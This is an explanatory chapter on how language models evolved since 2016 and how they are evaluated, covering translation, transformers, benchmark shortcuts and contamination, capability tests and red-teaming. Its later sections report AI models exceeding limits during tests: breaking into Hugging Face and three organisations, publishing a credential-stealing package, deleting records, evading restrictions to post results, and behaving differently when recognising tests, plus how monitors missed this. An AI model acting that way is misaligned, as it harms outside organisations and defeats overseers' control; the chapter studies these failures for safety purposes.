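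## Language models from 2016: from single tasks to general-purpose systems

A driverless car has one task, and its safety can be measured in crashes per mile. Language programs also used to have one task each, such as translating, filtering spam or transcribing speech, and researchers tested them on that task. From 2016 deep networks took over these tasks, and by 2020 a single network could attempt almost anything that involves text. This shift to general-purpose networks disrupted testing far more than the earlier shift to deep networks had.

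### Translation by phrase table

Until 2016 Google Translate was a phrase-based statistical system. Training went through millions of sentences with human translations, worked out which words corresponded, and stored matching phrases in a phrase table, each pair with a probability. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked them up, and searched for the combination with the highest score:

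score = w₁ ln(phrase probability) + w₂ ln(English probability) + …

The English probability came from a separate model of which English word sequences are common. People chose these terms and others, such as a penalty for changing the word order, and training fitted their weights.

As an invented example, suppose the table gives "powerful" a probability of 0.5 and "strong" a probability of 0.4 as translations of the German "starker", and that "strong tea" is 20 times as common in English as "powerful tea". With both weights at 1, "strong tea" scores higher by ln(0.4 × 20 / 0.5) = ln 16 = 2.77, so the program translates "starker Tee" correctly. If it had chosen "powerful tea", an engineer could have found the entry responsible, looked up the sentences it came from, and deleted the entry.

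Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the replacement. An eight-layer network turns the source sentence X into lists of numbers, and another eight-layer network writes the translation one word or piece of a word at a time. For each piece y, the network gives a probability that depends on the source and on what it has already written:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

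The neural translation system has no phrase table. When people compared its translations side by side with those of the phrase-based system, it made 60 percent fewer errors on average. This was an unusually large gain for one change of method, though the test used isolated, simple sentences, so the figure may not hold for long or difficult texts.

The Google team also trained the network further to raise its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. The score rose, but human judges saw no improvement, a mild case of the problem with the CoastRunners boat.

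### Fluent translations of the wrong sentence

Neural translation systems made a new kind of mistake. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and phrase-based systems on each of five kinds of text, then tested them on the other kinds. The table shows how the systems translated "Schaue um dich herum", a line from film subtitles that means "Look around you".

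| Training text | Neural translation | Phrase-based translation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

When the phrase-based systems failed, they usually left German words in the output, so readers could tell that something was wrong. The neural systems often produced a fluent English sentence unrelated to the source. The same difference appeared with single words in news stories. For example, a sentence about police closing in on a man used the verb "einkesselte", which was not in either system's training data. The phrase-based system left the verb in German, while the neural system wrote that the police had "stabbed" him.

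Neural translation systems were often better on familiar kinds of text when they had plenty of training data. Trained on 386 million words of English and Spanish, they scored 31.1 on BLEU, against 28.4 for a phrase-based system trained on the same sentences. But with 0.4 million words, they scored 1.6, against 16.4 for the phrase-based system. Koehn and Knowles added that it was hard to tell why a neural system had chosen a particular word, because the choice depended on large tables of numbers.

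*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that neural systems had caught up with phrase-based ones on unfamiliar kinds of text, as measured by BLEU. But human judges found the neural translations more fluent and less faithful to the source, a difference that the similar BLEU scores did not show. Language models still have this problem. Their fluent translations can contain errors that are noticeable only when compared with the source, as *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns, and most people who need a translation can't make that comparison.

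### Next-word prediction and the transformer

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next word. Training uses the same loss as AlexNet, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next word is already in the text. Researchers use the term "pretraining" for this training on general text.

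To predict well, a model must identify which earlier words matter. In "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", "it" refers to an animal several words back. Google's translator did this partly through attention, which takes a weighted average over all the words of the source text. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, built the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout.

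For each word, trained weights produce three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query of one word is multiplied by the key of another, number by number, and the products are added to give q · k. If each list has d numbers, the attention that a word pays to word j is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / (exp(q · k₁ / √d) + … + exp(q · kₙ / √d))

and the result passed on is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. Suppose that for "it" the quantities inside the exponentials are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat", 0 for "chased" and far below zero for the rest. The attention is then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the new description of "it" consists mostly of the value for "dog". A transformer does this many times in every layer. Earlier language networks read one word after another, but a transformer can process a whole passage at once in training, which suits graphics cards and made much larger models practical.

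### From BERT to GPT-3

In 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer with up to 340 million parameters. During pretraining, it learned by filling in words that researchers had hidden in ordinary text. Engineers then trained a copy further for each task, such as judging whether a film review was favourable. Most of the knowledge came from pretraining, but each copy still had one task, a labelled dataset and a held-out test set.

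OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and did not need a separately trained copy for each task. A user typed a few examples of a task followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. Given examples of addition, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit problems in OpenAI's test and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems.

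OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text and then had to find out what else it could do. It had not trained the model to add, so to check whether GPT-3 had memorised its answers to three-digit additions, OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the problems and found only 17.

Companies later trained such models further, on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions, and connected them to tools such as web browsers and code editors. By 2026 the same model might translate a letter, advise a patient and spend a day working on a piece of software.

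### Questions that models answered without reading them

The tests for language were already in trouble before GPT-3. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed online workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each kind. The instructions for SNLI gave an example that begins with two dogs running through a field:

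- True: There are animals outdoors.
- Open: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
- False: The pets are sitting on a couch.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers had habits, some of which match this example. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones like "animal" and "outdoors". For open ones, they added a purpose or a cause. For false ones, they often used "nobody", "never" or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and they also wrote about cats, probably because many of the original pictures showed dogs.

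The researchers then trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the workers' sentences. It never saw the sentences they were paired with, so it could not judge whether one followed from the other. It still chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI examples and 54 percent of MultiNLI examples, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

Models built for inference depended on the same cues. The best of three scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, with 93.4 percent on the questions that the word-counting classifier had answered correctly and 72.7 percent on the others. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, at 87.6 percent against 64.1 percent.

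These are shortcuts, like the hospital markers in the pneumonia X-rays. The held-out test could not reveal them because the same workers had written its questions. They are hard to remove. If researchers delete every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence is true or open. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the sentences instead of workers, and classifiers could still guess the labels from half of the question. In April 2026, researchers were still designing training methods to counteract words like "nobody", as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*.

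### Benchmarks that wore out

MultiNLI was one of nine tasks in GLUE, a 2018 benchmark that averaged a model's scores into a single number. GLUE's designers expected it to remain difficult for some time and later estimated that ordinary people would score 87.1. Models passed that score about a year after GLUE's release. SuperGLUE, a harder successor, appeared in 2019, and models passed its human score of 89.8 in early 2021. Some of the progress was real, but models could also earn part of their score from superficial cues, so outscoring people on GLUE did not mean that a model could read as well as they do.

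Pretraining made it harder to keep test questions out of the training data, because benchmarks are on the web and so is most training text. Hoeffding's bound guarantees nothing about a score on questions that appeared with their answers in the training text. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in its filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The company instead looked for questions that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and compared the scores with and without them. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions were flagged this way. In most cases, leaving them out hardly changed the score.

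That check would miss reworded or translated questions. Writing new questions is a better check. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both sets. But the questions are new only until someone publishes them, and an agent with internet access can look for the answers during the test.

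### How often models guess

A benchmark can also reward the wrong habit. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model never loses by guessing. Suppose that a wrong answer costs c points instead. A model that has a probability p of being right gains on average

p − c(1 − p)

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1 it should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with c = 3 only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that nearly all leading benchmarks used the scoring without a penalty, and that this was one reason models stated falsehoods so confidently.

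The testing firm Artificial Analysis separately measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it fails to answer a factual question correctly. In late 2026, the firm found large differences in this rate between leading models.

If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, an ordinary accuracy score would rank them equal, even if one gives 240 false answers, the other gives 20, and both decline to answer the rest. For a person who relies on the answers and can't check them, that difference in false answers matters more than a few points of accuracy.

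### Why a general-purpose model has no complete test

Better questions would not make it possible to test general-purpose models in the older way. A held-out test measures how often a system errs on inputs from a particular source, such as chest X-rays from two hospitals. A general-purpose model has no such source. Its users give it legal contracts, homework and malfunctioning code, the mixture changes from month to month, and nobody can draw a fair sample from next year's requests. There are also too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces. AlexNet had even more possible inputs, but each of them called for one of the same 1,000 labels. A language model's answer may be an essay, a program or a purchase, and many different answers may be acceptable.

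Developers also keep discovering abilities after training ends. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The model's weights had not changed, so the lower score partly reflected a poor prompt. Giving a model tools or more time to work, or letting copies of it work together, can have similar effects.

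### Dangerous-capability tests

Since AI companies can't test everything, they look hardest for a few abilities that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three planned tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training and before and after release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if tests lead the company to rate a model's abilities "High", it does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them.

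A success in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, since better instructions or tools might have led to success. Even a model that fails all of 100 attempts could, by the rule of three, have a true success rate of up to about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). If the true rate is one in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Testers therefore give the model good tools and plenty of time, and remove its safeguards, so that a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

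### Red-teaming and system cards

Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system misbehave. Like an attack on an image classifier, it can prove that a fault exists but not that none remain. Red teams have regularly found ways around the safeguards of leading models. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by hand. Such a count depends on how hard the attackers tried, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users will see such replies.

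Companies publish the results of their tests in system cards, which grew out of the model cards of 2019 and can run to hundreds of pages. The cards show which tests a company ran and how the model did, but the company chooses the tests and writes the report. Outside assessment is increasing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

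Safety practices vary widely between AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, outside reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran broader tests and used outside testers. They gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. An image classifier can't treat a test differently, because it has no information about why it was given a picture. A language model may recognize a test from its input, since its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests.

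In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. The same year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. By 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that a later model could recognise a test without mentioning it in writing, so such remarks were no longer a reliable guide to whether a model had recognised a test.

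If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluations could underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks and 1 percent of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate is 0.1 × 1 percent = 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Testing a million cases instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. This is an unusual kind of distribution shift because the model itself detects the difference between tests and real tasks.

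If a model recognises a test, that does not prove it behaves differently as a result. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but this takes a lot of work for long tasks that involve many websites, files and people. In 2026 several models also wrongly described the real internet as a test.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face after getting past the controls meant to isolate their test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

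Anthropic gave a much fuller account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, but that search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The models ran without their cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in capability tests, and none of the instructions said which systems were off limits.

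| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real | A copy of the whole internet, until it stopped |
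| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Mythos 5 went furthest. A document in the exercise mentioned that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model decided to publish one containing code to collect passwords and other credentials, then wait for the employee to install it.

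The model spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for cryptocurrency and payment credentials to buy a number. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and uploaded three versions of the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code. One of these scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

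### What the model's reasoning was worth

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It reached this conclusion by rerunning parts of the transcripts with small changes.

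Anthropic's team showed separate copies of Mythos 5 every result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only 1 percent of its actions. It once wrote that a PyPI page "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

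The team also added clues to the transcript just before the model committed to the upload. When the clues suggested that the system was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead with the upload in about 45 percent of reruns, the same share as before, and clues that the system was fake did not change that share either. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload every time. Reminding the model to stay within the exercise worked in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more steps since.

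These reruns covered short stretches of one transcript, and AI programs graded most of the results. They still weaken the explanation that the model was sincerely mistaken, because its behaviour hardly depended on what it wrote about its surroundings. They also show why a monitor should not rely on a model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads that reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour, and the safeguards on a released model would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

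Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. When it rebuilt the situation as a proper simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent, always after writing that the environment was simulated. That was true, so nobody knows how often they would do it on the real internet.

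Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of this. None of them had combined an exercise that had no intended solution within its limits with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The company has since added a test that does.

Isolating the exercises properly would have prevented all four incidents, but in another case that summer, the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online. A capability test removes safeguards from a strong model and urges it to attack something, so once models are good enough at the task, the test needs the precautions that people once associated with release.

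### Layers of protection and safety cases

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training in August while it rebuilt its controls, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new system, which assumes that any single protection may fail. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarised its three stages:

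| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, with access to the internet and company code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | The public | The same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse |

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Before release, it goes through more tests, including outside tests for the most capable models, and OpenAI publishes a system card. During research, a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

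On September 20, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now stops such jobs automatically when the software detects internet access.

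A company needs an argument as well as test results to justify moving a model from one stage to the next. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that this argument take the form of a safety case, as in aviation and nuclear power, for use in companies' own decisions and by regulators. A safety case for a language model could claim that the model cannot do serious harm, that isolation and monitoring would prevent it from doing so, or that it would not try to.

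While a model is weak, capability tests are fairly good evidence that it can't carry out dangerous tasks. A model that can't find simple flaws in software, even with every assistance, is unlikely to break into a bank's computers. That argument fails as models improve, and in August OpenAI warned that Astra, then its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The case for safety must then rest on containment, which failed in July, or on the model's good behaviour, which is especially hard to measure if the model recognises tests.

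OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

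### Whether such tests are enough to act on

OpenAI's experience with a model built to work alone for long periods is the best argument that imperfect tests can support present decisions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several faults that the company's tests missed. In one case, the model worked for an hour to get around restrictions so that it could post its results publicly, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. But only some staff had access to the model, and they were being monitored. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. In replays of the earlier cases, the new safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour. On this view, no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, but it doesn't need to if a company releases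 models gradually and can withdraw them.

In its assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and its safeguards are on. But in the same document, Anthropic says that building tests that reflect how a model will behave in use is still an open research problem, and gives this as one reason for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models.

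The disagreement depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that invents facts or flatters its users, and the tests, combined with monitoring, are good enough for that decision. Deleted records and stolen credentials are harder to put right, and a single failure might be enough for a model to bring down a power network. Timing also matters because most of these tests exist to inform decisions about release, yet unreleased research models entered Hugging Face's systems and the accounts in Anthropic's exercise.
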